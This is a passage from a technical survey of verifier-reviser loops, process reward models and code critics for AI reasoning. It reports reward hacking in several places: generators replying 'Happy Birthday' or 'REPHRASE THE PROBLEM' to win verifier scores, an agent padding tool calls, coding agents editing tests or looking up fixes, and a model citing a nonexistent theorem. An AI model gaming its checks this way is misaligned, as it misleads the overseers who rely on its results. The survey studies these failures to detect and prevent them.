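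For the price of ProofCouncil's run, one could have asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro for about 27 solutions to each problem. The test didn't include that baseline, so it can't show whether ProofCouncil solved the two extra problems by checking and revising or by making more attempts. A verifier would still have to pick the right solution from the 27. Referees often found that failed solutions were careful in the routine steps but made a vague or falsely cited claim at the hardest step.

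### When to give up

A system that returns nothing when it fails gives its users less to check. On the Erdős problems, mathematicians examined 212 candidates to find 13 that answered the intended question, or about 16 for each one found. If Aletheia had returned an answer to every problem, they would have had to examine 700, or 54 for each. Screening still took much longer than the run. Aletheia finished in about a week, but non-specialists took until 21 December to narrow down the candidates before experts began their detailed review.

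A system can decline to answer many problems and still give unreliable answers to the rest. Aletheia gave no answer to 70% of the Erdős problems, and more than two thirds of its gradable answers were flawed. Declining to answer worked much better on FutureMath, so developers have to measure accuracy on answered problems again for each new kind of problem.

The right limit on attempts is hard to set in advance. All of Aletheia's FirstProof answers took more compute than its solution to Erdős Problem 1051, one of the two it had solved in full. Problem 7 took ten times more compute than anything the team had seen before. A lower limit would have prevented both the correct, publishable proof in run B and the proof with the hidden error in run A.

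When a system can't finish a proof, an honest partial answer is a useful alternative to returning nothing. ProofCouncil made some progress on a geometry problem and reported that it hadn't proved the result. For the same problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, from a paper that doesn't contain that theorem. Both submissions failed, but the referees could use ProofCouncil's account of what was missing.

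A loop can also stop working without anyone noticing. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a system on an open problem in coding theory and recorded every model call. The system accepted a proof only if three verifiers, based on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all approved it. It counted a missing or unreadable answer as a rejection.

Twelve proofs reached the verifiers. In ten cases, the Claude verifier returned either no readable output or a technical error, so the system couldn't have accepted even a perfect proof. The logs recorded these failures as ordinary rejections. Recording "no verdict" separately from "rejected", and repeating the check, would have exposed the problem. A limit of 5 on how deeply the prover could call copies of itself also failed, and one run reached a depth of 108. The three runs cost $5,694 in total.

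In three of the twelve cases, the Gemini verifier approved a proof that the GPT verifier rejected. Each proof claimed to settle the open problem, so a system with only the Gemini verifier would have announced a solution three times. No expert read those proofs. The study also didn't include repeated runs of the Gemini verifier on the same proof, so its results don't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of checking again.

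### Storing accepted claims

A long research problem may need more work than fits in one attempt, and a failed proof can contain a useful lemma. Several systems from 2026 therefore keep a store of intermediate claims that later attempts can use. This saves compute, but a wrong claim in the store can invalidate every proof that relies on it. If 2% of stored claims are wrong and a proof uses 30 of them, the proof has about a 45% chance of using at least one wrong claim, assuming errors are independent.

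*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Ansatz, a system that keeps two linked records. One holds claims that a separate verifier has accepted, along with the claims each one depends on. The other holds plans, failed approaches, counterexamples and other unfinished work. If the system withdraws an accepted claim, it also removes everything recorded as depending on it. A claim from another project can suggest an idea, but the system must prove it again before using it. These rules limit the damage from an error once someone finds it, provided that the recorded dependencies are complete, but they don't help anyone find it.

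Ansatz's own verifier accepted complete proofs for nine of the ten problems in the second First Proof batch, and the team counted a partial result on the tenth as a pass. By the same standard, Danus, an earlier system with a shared store of claims, passed seven. Jiang and colleagues distinguish these results from expert validation. In the refereed test, every system failed on the same three of the ten problems, so Ansatz's verifier accepted proofs for some problems that no system had passed under refereeing. Those proofs would be the most informative for experts to read.

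Xu and colleagues found a less obvious problem, that a store can save claims from an argument a verifier is refuting. Their system extracted lemmas from verifiers' reports as well as from proofs, and 24 of the 93 lemmas it added came from criticisms of rejected proofs. One report corrected a calculation by showing that the proof's equation gave $p = 3/7$. The system stored the equation and its solution as a result, without recording that they came from the refuted argument. Such lemmas appeared in 174 of the 1,469 answers that the store returned to provers. The study didn't measure whether they led to worse proofs. The other 69 lemmas didn't come from accepted proofs either, because the system never accepted a proof.

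### Adding a formal proof checker

A proof assistant such as Lean or Coq checks a proof written in a formal language, one inference at a time. It replaces the model's judgement of each step with a fixed procedure, so those steps don't need repeated checks or majority votes. The loop can run until the proof assistant accepts the proof.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a verifier-reviser loop. One agent writes a proof and submits it to Coq. If Coq rejects it, a second agent receives the error message and the unproved goal, and revises the proof until Coq accepts it or the attempts run out. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in four modules of Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, in about 380 hours of model time. Nobody intervened after the start. People had already written the statements in Coq, so Aria only had to find the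 proofs.

Research mathematics usually starts with a statement in ordinary language, which somebody has to translate into a formal language such as Lean. In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this translation goes wrong. Their system translated 143 statements from theoretical computer science into Lean. Nearly all the translations compiled, but only about 57% to 62% kept the original meaning. The others may, for example, have changed an assumption or the order of quantifiers. Lean can verify a proof of a mistranslated statement without showing anything about the original theorem.

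Turing Agent therefore has one agent for translating the theorem into Lean and others for proving it. The translating agent compares the Lean statement with the original text and revises it until it passes both Lean and this review. The main statement then stays fixed, so a proving agent can't weaken the theorem to make its task easier. When a proving agent splits a goal into smaller claims, Lean must first confirm that those claims together imply the goal. The system still depends on a model to review whether a statement keeps its intended meaning. To save compute, it reviews intermediate claims only when an agent requests it.

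In March 2026, Feng and colleagues wrote that formal systems couldn't yet express the questions of interest on most research frontiers. That is already less true of some fields. OpenAI's October 2026 collection of AI-generated mathematics includes 121 problems in theoretical computer science, and all but 22 came with complete Lean verification. Chen and colleagues highlight three of those 22 whose proofs Turing Agent completed. One of these proofs needed about a hundred auxiliary claims.

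A complete formal proof still leaves work for human readers. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) considers an earlier OpenAI collection of ten results, whose records list no unproved placeholders in the main formal theorems. A formal check establishes the statement as encoded, given the definitions, imported results and axioms it uses. It would not have caught the 50 Erdős answers that gave valid proofs but misread the question, if the formal statements had repeated the misreading.

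## Training the generator on step scores and revisions

A verifier-reviser loop improves one solution at a time, and the generator may repeat the mistake on the next problem. Training can make the improvement permanent, either by using the verifier's step scores as rewards or by having the generator learn from revisions of its failed attempts. Training on step scores relies more on the verifier, because its scores are the reward. Revisions can still be selected for training by checking their final answers.

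### Adding scores, taking the minimum and rewarding change

In reinforcement learning, each update makes a step more or less likely according to the credit that step receives. A developer has to choose how to turn step scores into credit.

The simplest way to combine step scores into a reward is to add them up. Six steps at 0.9 then earn 5.4 and three steps at 0.9 earn 2.7, so a generator can double its reward by splitting every step in two. Using the lowest score instead gives 0.9 in both cases, which removes the reward for padding. But it favours short solutions, because each extra step is another chance for the verifier to score a correct step too low.

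Another option is to reward the change in step value. Let $V(P_i)$ be the generator's chance of reaching the right answer after $i$ steps, where $P_0$ is the bare question. The reward for step $i$ is

$$r_i = V(P_i) - V(P_{i-1}).$$

Over a solution with $n$ steps, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i = V(P_n) - V(P_0).$$

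A line that restates the problem leaves the value unchanged, so it gets zero reward. The final value, $V(P_n)$, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The starting value, $V(P_0)$, is the same for every solution to the problem, so the total reward is the outcome reward minus a constant. Here are the rewards for the three pen solutions, using invented values that start at 0.875.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
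|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (96, 81, 162) | 0 | +0.100 | +0.025 | +0.125 |
| Faulty (96, 71, 142) | 0 | −0.750 | −0.125 | −0.875 |
| Lucky (96, 71, 162) | 0 | −0.750 | +0.875 | +0.125 |

The false statement in the lucky solution, 71 × 2 = 162, gets the largest reward of any step in the table because it brings the solution back to the correct answer.

These rewards are less noisy than an outcome reward alone. Reinforcement learning usually credits step $t$ with all the rewards from that step onwards, which here add up to $V(P_n) - V(P_{t-1})$. Because $V(P_{t-1})$ doesn't depend on what the generator writes at step $t$, the average update is the same as with the outcome reward alone. Crediting each step only with the change in $V$ at that step also leaves the average update the same, and it puts most of the blame for 142 on step 2. Neither method adds new information about which steps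 are valid.

This holds if the values are exact. If a learned verifier estimates them, its errors on intermediate steps cancel out of the total, but an error in the last score doesn't. Checking the final answer directly is therefore safer than relying on the verifier's last score.

### Minimum-form rewards

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compares summed and minimum rewards in a method called PURE. The verifier was trained on the human step labels in PRM800K, so its failures can't be due to automatic labelling.

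One of their training examples has three lines of planning followed by six lines of solution, with the first error in line 5. When each line's credit was the sum of the scores from that line onwards, the planning lines got 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. All six solution lines got negative credit, including line 4, which comes before the error. Updates like this teach the generator to plan and never solve anything. With the minimum form, all nine lines had credit below zero, and line 5 got the most negative credit.

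To get this effect from software that adds rewards, the team reweights the scores before adding them:

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

When $T$ is low, such as the 0.1 used in the experiments, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum is close to the minimum. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

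| Reward during training | Average of all five | AMC 2023 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the starting model) | 39.5% | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| final answers | 48.3% | 60.0% | 45.3% |
| step scores, minimum form | 49.3% | 60.0% | 45.4% |
| step scores, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 82.5% | 46.0% |

Almost all of the combined method's lead comes from AMC 2023, a contest set of 40 problems. The combined method also had the highest average with two other starting models, by 2 to 3 points. The gain in speed is larger. Training with step scores reached the same accuracy as training on final answers in about 30% of the updates. Training with summed scores collapsed early, at update 25, and by update 80 the average had dropped to around 30%, well below the starting model.

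The minimum form delayed exploitation of the verifier but didn't prevent it. In the run that used only step scores, the scores were still rising at update 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply, and every experiment of this kind ended the same way. The generator had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The verifier scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. A reply with one harmless step also has no low-scoring step to reduce the minimum. Supplying known answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable.

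This verifier did well on the usual test, ProcessBench, where it scored 57.5, slightly above the earlier verifier trained on the same human labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge step verifiers by their effect on the model trained with them, and this case supports that view.

### Measuring progress under a different model

Rewards for change can add more than lower noise if the values come from a different model. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Progress*, call this other model the prover. They train a verifier, which they call a process advantage verifier, to predict how much each step changes the prover's chance of success. With $\pi$ for the generator and $\mu$ for the prover, the credit for step $i$ is

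$$V_\pi(P_i) + \alpha\,\big[V_\mu(P_i) - V_\mu(P_{i-1})\big],$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

If the prover is the generator itself, the part in brackets gives the same average update as the outcome reward, as shown above, so it doesn't change the direction of training. A very weak prover fails whichever step it starts from, so its chance of success hardly changes between steps. The same is true of a very strong prover, because it succeeds from any step. After the wrong step 96 − 15 = 71, for example, it would correct the mistake and still reach 162, so the step would not lower its chance of success.

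Best-of-$K$ shows why an intermediate prover works. A prover that makes $K$ attempts and keeps any correct answer succeeds with probability $1-(1-V_\pi)^K$. Suppose the generator succeeds 20% of the time after a sound step and 5% after a faulty alternative.

| Attempts by the prover | Success after the sound step | Success after the faulty step | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the generator itself) | 20% | 5% | 15 |
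| 4 | 59% | 19% | 40 |
| 32 | 99.9% | 81% | 19 |
| 128 | about 100% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

When Setlur and colleagues used these rewards to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked best, and two and 32 were both worse. They also proved that the guaranteed improvement from a small update grows with

$$\operatorname{Var}_\pi[A_\mu] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[A_\mu A_\pi],$$

where $A$ is the change in a model's chance of success. The prover has to distinguish between the steps the generator might write, and its preferences must not run too strongly against the generator's own. A prover weaker than the generator can meet both conditions.

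For reinforcement learning, the team trained Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH problems. Progress rewards raised accuracy by more than 7 points over outcome rewards alone, and the 2-billion-parameter model needed a sixth as many updates to reach the same accuracy. The saving in compute was smaller, at about $2.5 \times 10^{18}$ operations compared with $5.9 \times 10^{18}$ for outcome rewards. The verifier also needed roughly ten times as much training data as an outcome reward model. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both generators, although both soon surpassed it at solving the problems.

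Progress rewards also preserved variety in the model's samples. With 64 or more samples per problem, the small model trained on outcomes found a right answer less often than it had before reinforcement learning. The model trained on progress did better than this model at every sample count up to 128.

The prover's values would cancel too if each step got credit for all later changes as well as its own, so the method credits each step only with its own change. Rewarding the prover's chance of success itself, instead of the change in it, worked poorly. The generator learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", a step from which a good prover can still succeed. It answered 104,005 when asked how many four-person committees a club of 25 can form, but the correct answer is 12,650.

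Rewarding progress in this sense is quite different from process supervision. Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should not mainly measure correctness, because a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to discover an answer. Their results are for final answers, so they don't show whether the reasoning became sounder.

### Updating the verifier during training

A fixed verifier keeps its mistakes while the generator learns to exploit them. PRIME, described by Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, keeps training the verifier alongside the generator. It uses the log-probability ratios described earlier as step rewards, and each round works as follows:

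1. The generator writes several solutions to each problem.
2. A program checks the outcomes.
3. The system trains the verifier on these solutions, labelled right or wrong.
4. The generator's update combines step rewards with the outcome reward, measured against the other solutions to the same problem.

PRIME needs no step labels or extra completions. Cui and colleagues report an average gain of 15.1% over the model before reinforcement learning. Their final model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth of its training data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the step rewards, since training on outcomes alone would also have improved the model. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, PRIME's model averaged 48.9%, while their own model, trained from the same base on outcomes alone, averaged 48.3%. The training recipes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't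 suggest a large benefit from step rewards.

The telescoping argument helps explain why. According to *rePIRL* (2026), PRIME assumes that each step reward equals the difference between two consecutive values, so the rewards add up to the verifier's score for the whole solution. The verifier learned to give that score from final answers. PRIME therefore spreads a judgement of the outcome over the steps, and a solution that reaches the right answer by luck still counts as right. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* introduced this kind of verifier and found no further gain from adding Math-Shepherd's step labels. Those labels also come from final answers, so they may have added little new information.

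*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a separate problem, which is that PRIME's verifier learns to score complete solutions, but the generator is trained on its scores for partial ones. PRIME also needs a right-or-wrong outcome, according to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), so it doesn't apply directly to tasks with partial credit.

### Restarting failed solutions

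STRIDE, from May 2026, uses the verifier's written criticism to produce new attempts and lets the final answer decide their reward. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, alternate between three kinds of update, in a ratio of 9 to 3 to 1:

1. They train the generator on whole solutions, with a reward for the right final answer.
2. They train the verifier to criticise each step and then judge the whole solution. It gets a reward if its overall verdict matches the answer check.
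3. They take solutions that failed and that the verifier rejected, restart them at the flagged step and at every earlier step, and train the generator on the results.

In the faulty pen solution, the verifier might flag step 2 and write that 96 − 15 is 81. The generator would restart from step 2 using this criticism. It would also restart from step 1 without the criticism, in case the error came before the flagged step or the verifier flagged the wrong one.

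From each starting point, the generator writes $K$ continuations. Continuation $k$ gets an outcome $c_k$ of 1 or 0, and its credit is

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{c_k - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}.$$

If two of eight continuations reach 162, those two get credit of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight fail, the credit is zero and the generator learns nothing from them. A continuation that follows bad criticism and reaches 162 by luck still gets the full reward, so the team's conclusion that bad criticism can't harm the generator is too strong.

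With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, STRIDE averaged 51.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. Outcome-only training averaged 37.0%, and TANGO, a 2025 method that trains a similar verifier but turns its criticism into step scores, averaged 46.1%. With Llama 3.1, STRIDE averaged 36.0%, outcome-only training 32.3%, and TANGO 33.5%. The comparison holds the number of generator updates constant but not the amount of sampling, and restarts require extra samples.

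The team also measured accuracy on 500 MATH problems with parts of the method removed. The last column covers problems on which every ordinary attempt had failed.

| Where solutions restart | Criticism shown | Accuracy | Failed attempts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| no restarts | no | 74.6% | – |
| flagged step only | no | 74.8% | 1.2% |
| flagged step only | yes | 78.5% | 3.4% |
| flagged and earlier steps | no | 79.1% | 3.8% |
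| flagged and earlier steps | yes | 84.6% | 6.8% |
| flagged and earlier steps, with step scores in the reward | yes | 82.6% | 5.2% |

Restarting from several steps without criticism gave nearly half of the total gain. Adding step scores to the reward lowered accuracy by 2 points, or ten problems, which is weak evidence that the scores do harm. A useful extra baseline would restart solutions at random steps with the same amount of sampling.

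During training, the share of errors that the verifier located correctly rose from 8% to 68%, although nobody had labelled individual steps. A verifier trained only on overall verdicts can thus learn to find errors, but it still missed the location about a third of the time, and these figures rely on grading by another model, GPT-5.

### Revision as a trained skill

A generator trained on questions and their revised solutions learns to get the problem right the first time, but if the training examples also include the failed drafts, it learns to revise.

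RISE, by Yuxiao Qu and colleagues (2024), was an early method for teaching revision over several attempts. The model wrote a series of attempts and was then trained on better replies to its own mistakes, taken from a stronger model or from the best of several samples by the same model. Training a model to imitate stored corrections has two problems. The mistakes in the data differ from those the model currently makes, and the model can learn to leave its first answer almost unchanged. SCoRe, by Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), used reinforcement learning to avoid both. It first trained the second attempt while holding the first close to the original model's. It then trained both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

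That bonus rewards a change in correctness between attempts, much as progress rewards do between steps. If the bonus is large enough and the first attempt also gets credit for it, the model can earn more reward by deliberately making a mistake and then correcting it.

More recent methods differ mainly in where the feedback comes from. PAG (2025) has the generator act as its own verifier, Critique-GRPO (2025) combines written criticism with numerical rewards, and R³L (2026) has the model reflect on a failure and then try again. Zhang, Ma and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind rely on a fixed critic or on the model itself. Their method, STRIDE, keeps training a separate verifier. When they froze the verifier without training it first, accuracy on the 500 MATH problems was 75.2%, only slightly above the 74.6% from outcome-only training.

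Detailed feedback can also make a model worse when it isn't backed by a check on the outcome. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers with software tools. In one version, a frozen copy of the model was given written suggestions for every turn, and the model in training learned to match the copy's word probabilities without access to the suggestions. The trained model's average score fell from 0.284 to 0.044, and its reasoning shrank from 644 characters per turn to 59. The team didn't establish why.

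### DeepSeek-R1's objections

The report on DeepSeek-R1 (2025), a leading model trained largely on outcome rewards, listed process reward models among the approaches that hadn't worked. DeepSeek gave three reasons. General reasoning is hard to divide into well-defined steps. Automatic step labels were unsatisfactory, and human ones didn't scale. Using a learned step verifier led the generator to exploit it, and retraining the verifier took more resources and complicated the process. DeepSeek still thought process reward models were useful for ranking samples and guiding a search.

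Later work answers part of this. Dividing the work into steps is fairly easy when a solution comes in lines or an agent acts in turns, though it remains awkward for long scratch reasoning. Automatic labels have improved, but verifiers trained on them still fail to catch many solutions that reach the right answer by luck. By Setlur and colleagues' figures, step rewards need less compute once the verifier exists. Later in 2025, DeepSeek itself used a learned verifier as the reward for DeepSeekMath-V2, but that verifier scores whole proofs rather than individual steps.

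The objection is still serious for large models. The generators in the experiments above have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger generators may be better at finding a verifier's weaknesses.

### Limiting exploitation

The film-trailer study shows exploitation outside mathematics. Besides the outcome reward, Zhao, Cao and Hu gave each turn a score from a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The weight of these scores stayed at 0.5 in one run, while in another it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30 of 50.

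| Training | Average task score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| outcome only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| outcome and turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| outcome and turn scores, falling weight | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With a fixed weight, the turn scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent continued to inspect footage, which the judge rated favorably, and often ran out of its budget before delivering an edit. The training didn't add up scores over turns, so avoiding sums isn't enough to stop padding.

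Reducing the weight kept most of the early benefit. Nearly all the gain over outcome-only training came from one task, the final edit with sound and transitions, which took the most turns. On the other three tasks, the average was 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. The team chose when to reduce the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, so another task may need a different schedule.

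Stopping early is a cruder remedy. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reused PURE's training code and reported results from the last model saved before a run degenerated. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but the results don't show how often training fails, and the method relies on someone noticing the failure.

None of these remedies yet shows that a generator can train safely on step scores alone, because they all depend on outcomes. PRIME needs outcomes to update its verifier, PURE uses them for a tenth of its problems, and the falling-weight method relies on them later in training. Early stopping also needs some measure other than the verifier's scores.

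### Whether outcome supervision needs more data

A theoretical objection is that step labels may be unnecessary in the first place. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied how much data a learner needs if it sees only the total reward of each attempt. Their method finds step rewards whose sums match the observed totals and then uses them for training. For a new model $\pi$, the error in its estimated performance is at most proportional to

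$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{|\mathcal{D}|}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of attempts in the data, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of reward functions considered and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model reaches some situation and takes some action there, and how often the model that produced the data did so.

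Learning from step rewards depends on the same kind of coverage as learning from totals. Neither requires coverage of whole attempts, which can be exponentially harder to achieve. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than step-by-step supervision, apart from factors that grow as a power of $H$. The result assumes that the true reward function is among those considered and that the attempts are independent samples.

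For language models, the coverage condition is much harder to meet. The "situation" is usually all the text so far, so the final situation contains the entire solution, and covering every situation means covering every solution. If a new model is twice as likely to write each of ten steps in some solution, the ratio for the last step is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that add one token at a time. Their bound helps more in settings such as robotics, where many different histories lead to the same situation.

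The theorem also defines the total as the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards penalise invalid steps, the lucky pen solution must get a lower total than the correct one, but a check of the final answer gives both the same score. The theorem therefore shows that totals reflecting the quality of every step can replace separate step labels, but it doesn't show that final answers can.

Another of their results supports progress rewards. Rewarding each step by how much it changes any model's chance of success leads to the same best generator as training on outcomes, provided the estimates are accurate and the training finds the optimum. This is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' advice to choose the prover carefully, because they are concerned with how quickly the generator improves, not how good it would become with unlimited training.

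### Signs that the generator is exploiting the verifier

The clearest sign that the generator is exploiting the verifier is that the verifier's scores rise while the share of solutions experts judge correct doesn't. Checking only final answers takes less work and exposed the empty replies in PURE, but it can't detect a generator that is learning to reach correct answers through faulty reasoning. A developer can have experts grade solutions from successive saved models without telling them which model wrote each one. With 200 solutions from each model, half of them correct, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 5 percentage points. Samples of that size would show a large drop in correctness but not a gradual decline.

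A change in the number of steps is an earlier warning sign. Tool calls tripled in the film-trailer study, and in PURE one faulty way of averaging rewards led the generator to put the whole solution into a single step. Either change is suspicious if correctness doesn't improve too. Longer reasoning alone is weak evidence of a problem, since the trailer model with the falling weight wrote longer reasoning than the outcome-trained model and also scored higher.

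Wording may also converge, as it did on "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". Cheng and colleagues tracked repetition in a run with doubled step rewards. Until update 360, none of the answers marked correct were highly repetitive. Then some long, repetitive answers passed the answer check, and training collapsed at update 365. The team tried giving such answers no reward, but the generator began repeating itself in ways their measure couldn't detect. A measure of repetition is therefore more useful as a warning if it isn't part of the reward. The team saved the model only every 50 updates, so a collapse this fast could erase up to 50 updates of good training.

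## Code, tool use and tasks without a checkable answer

Mathematics suits verifier-reviser systems unusually well because its problems have known answers, its solutions are written line by line, and a reviser can delete a bad line without side effects. Most other work lacks at least one of these features.

Labelling steps by rollouts requires a program that can check whether each completion succeeded. Even where such a program exists, rollouts on long tasks take a lot of compute. To label one attempt in which a software agent takes 150 actions, running eight completions from every action adds about 89,000 further actions. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls such sampling impractical for long tasks.

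Checking each step also requires dividing the work into steps, and a program or an essay may have no clear boundaries between them. Some of an agent's actions may be irreversible. A developer can copy a folder of code and restart from the copy, but can't restore a customer's inbox after the agent has sent the wrong email. Rollouts from that point would send more emails, and a reviser couldn't unsend the first one.

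### Workflows that a program can check in full

Some planning tasks have rules that a program can check completely. *Governance Records as Supervision* (Salas, 2026) used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a model lists the moves that rearrange a set of blocks. An existing program, VAL, checks whether a plan works. Qwen3-14B, in its slower reasoning mode, attempted 32 puzzles up to eight times each, and VAL accepted a plan for 24 of them. Salas then trained the same model on those 24 plans to answer without reasoning first.

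On 80 new puzzles, the number of valid plans rose from 1 to 57, compared with 30 for the reasoning mode. Eight more training runs with different random seeds each produced between 45 and 70 valid plans.

A second experiment tested whether the method of choosing training plans matters. The model had written 52 correctly formatted plans for the same 24 puzzles, and each of three methods selected one plan per puzzle.

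| Who chose the plans | Valid plans among the 24 | New puzzles solved, first run | New puzzles solved, average of eight later runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAL | 24 | 64% | 39.0% |
| The model itself | 20 | 43% | 35.8% |
| Nobody (a random correctly formatted plan) | 15 | 34% | 27.3% |

The first run suggests a large benefit from cleaner training data, but the later runs don't confirm it. VAL's choices clearly beat the model's own in two of the eight runs and clearly lost in one, with no clear difference in the other five (p = 0.37). Against random choice, VAL clearly won four runs and the other four were inconclusive (p = 0.07), which missed the standard Salas had set in advance.

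One training run on a small dataset can't settle which labels are better, so this result doesn't show that invalid plans are harmless. VAL's set and the model's set differed in only four of 24 plans. All three sets also came from puzzles for which VAL had already found a valid plan, so even the random choice benefited from the verifier. Without VAL, a developer would also have trained on failed attempts at the other eight puzzles.

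### Tests as a partial verifier for code

Tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they check only the cases that somebody included. Suppose a model must write a function for the pen shop's income, and the only test uses the original numbers. A function that prices all 96 pens at 2 dollars and always subtracts 30 dollars returns 162 and passes, much like the lucky solution. A second test with 10 faulty pens would reveal the error, because the right answer is then 172 and the function still returns 162.

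Tests can also reject correct code. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team examined coding tasks it had built automatically from changes to public software projects. Some tests checked behaviour unrelated to the written task, and others required the program to reproduce a typo. Low-quality tasks were much more common among those a model never solved, so a task that looks hard may be broken.

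Agents in training also find shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix or editing the tests. The Qwen team added a filter for bad tasks and a monitor that examines the agent's actions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the share of tasks solved through shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If these two shares add up to the overall pass rate, that rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so test results alone would have made the better agent look worse. The monitor is a kind of process supervision, because it evaluates how the agent reached a passing result.

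Scoring parts of a program requires a decision about what a step is. A verifier that scores every line may face hundreds of steps. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *FunPRM*, prompt the generator to divide its program into short functions and treat each function as a step. They label the functions by rollouts and then adjust the labels using tests of finished programs:

1. Train the verifier for one update on the current labels.
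2. Measure how well it now predicts which finished programs pass their tests.
3. Change the labels in the direction that would improve those predictions, and repeat.

The team used the verifier to choose among eight programs that o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, wrote for each of 131 problems. The chosen programs solved 80.9% of the problems, compared with 79.4% for an outcome reward model and 77.1% without selection. The verifier's lead over the outcome reward model is two problems. The main function comes first in each program and calls functions the generator hasn't written yet, so the main function's score is partly a prediction of whether the generator will write them correctly.

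A model can be trained to critique code using tests, without anyone labelling its critiques. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic called CTRL whenever the generator's revised program passed the tests. The critic doesn't see test results when in use. The results below are for CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. "Fixed" and "broken" are the shares of all problems where revision corrected a wrong first attempt or made a correct one wrong.

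| Feedback for the revision | Problems solved | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (first attempt) | 7.88% | – | – |
| the generator's own criticism | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| the generator's own criticism, with test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0% |
| CTRL, one round | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| CTRL, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

One round with CTRL helped as much as showing the generator the test results. But at these rates, the break-even formula for revision implies that CTRL would do more harm than good if starting accuracy were above about 32%. The rates depend on the generator, however, and CTRL also improved the stronger GPT-4o.

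Learning to criticise may also help a generator write code. In *Critique-Coder* (2025), a model trained on both criticism and code writing scored 2.4 points higher on a coding benchmark than one trained only on code writing. Training only on criticism gave worse results than training only on code writing.

### CriticGPT and its successor

CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, was an early attempt to review code that tests had not shown to be right or wrong, but its training still relied on people. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked critiques of the altered code, and reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that they would rate highly. Because the contractors had inserted the bugs, the location of each bug was known without any rollouts,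 so this approach could also work for text that no program can check.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique they wrote themselves. On bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial faults much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims tended to contain both more real bugs and more false ones.

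In another test, contractors edited critiques written by CriticGPT. Together they caught about as many bugs as the model alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did, but more than people working without it. The contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they contributed largely by removing false alarms. In an automatic loop, a reviser would act on those false alarms unless something like meta-verification removed them first.

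CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code. Its successor, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, can search a whole codebase and run programs. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5, this access increased the number of serious bugs caught and reduced false alarms.

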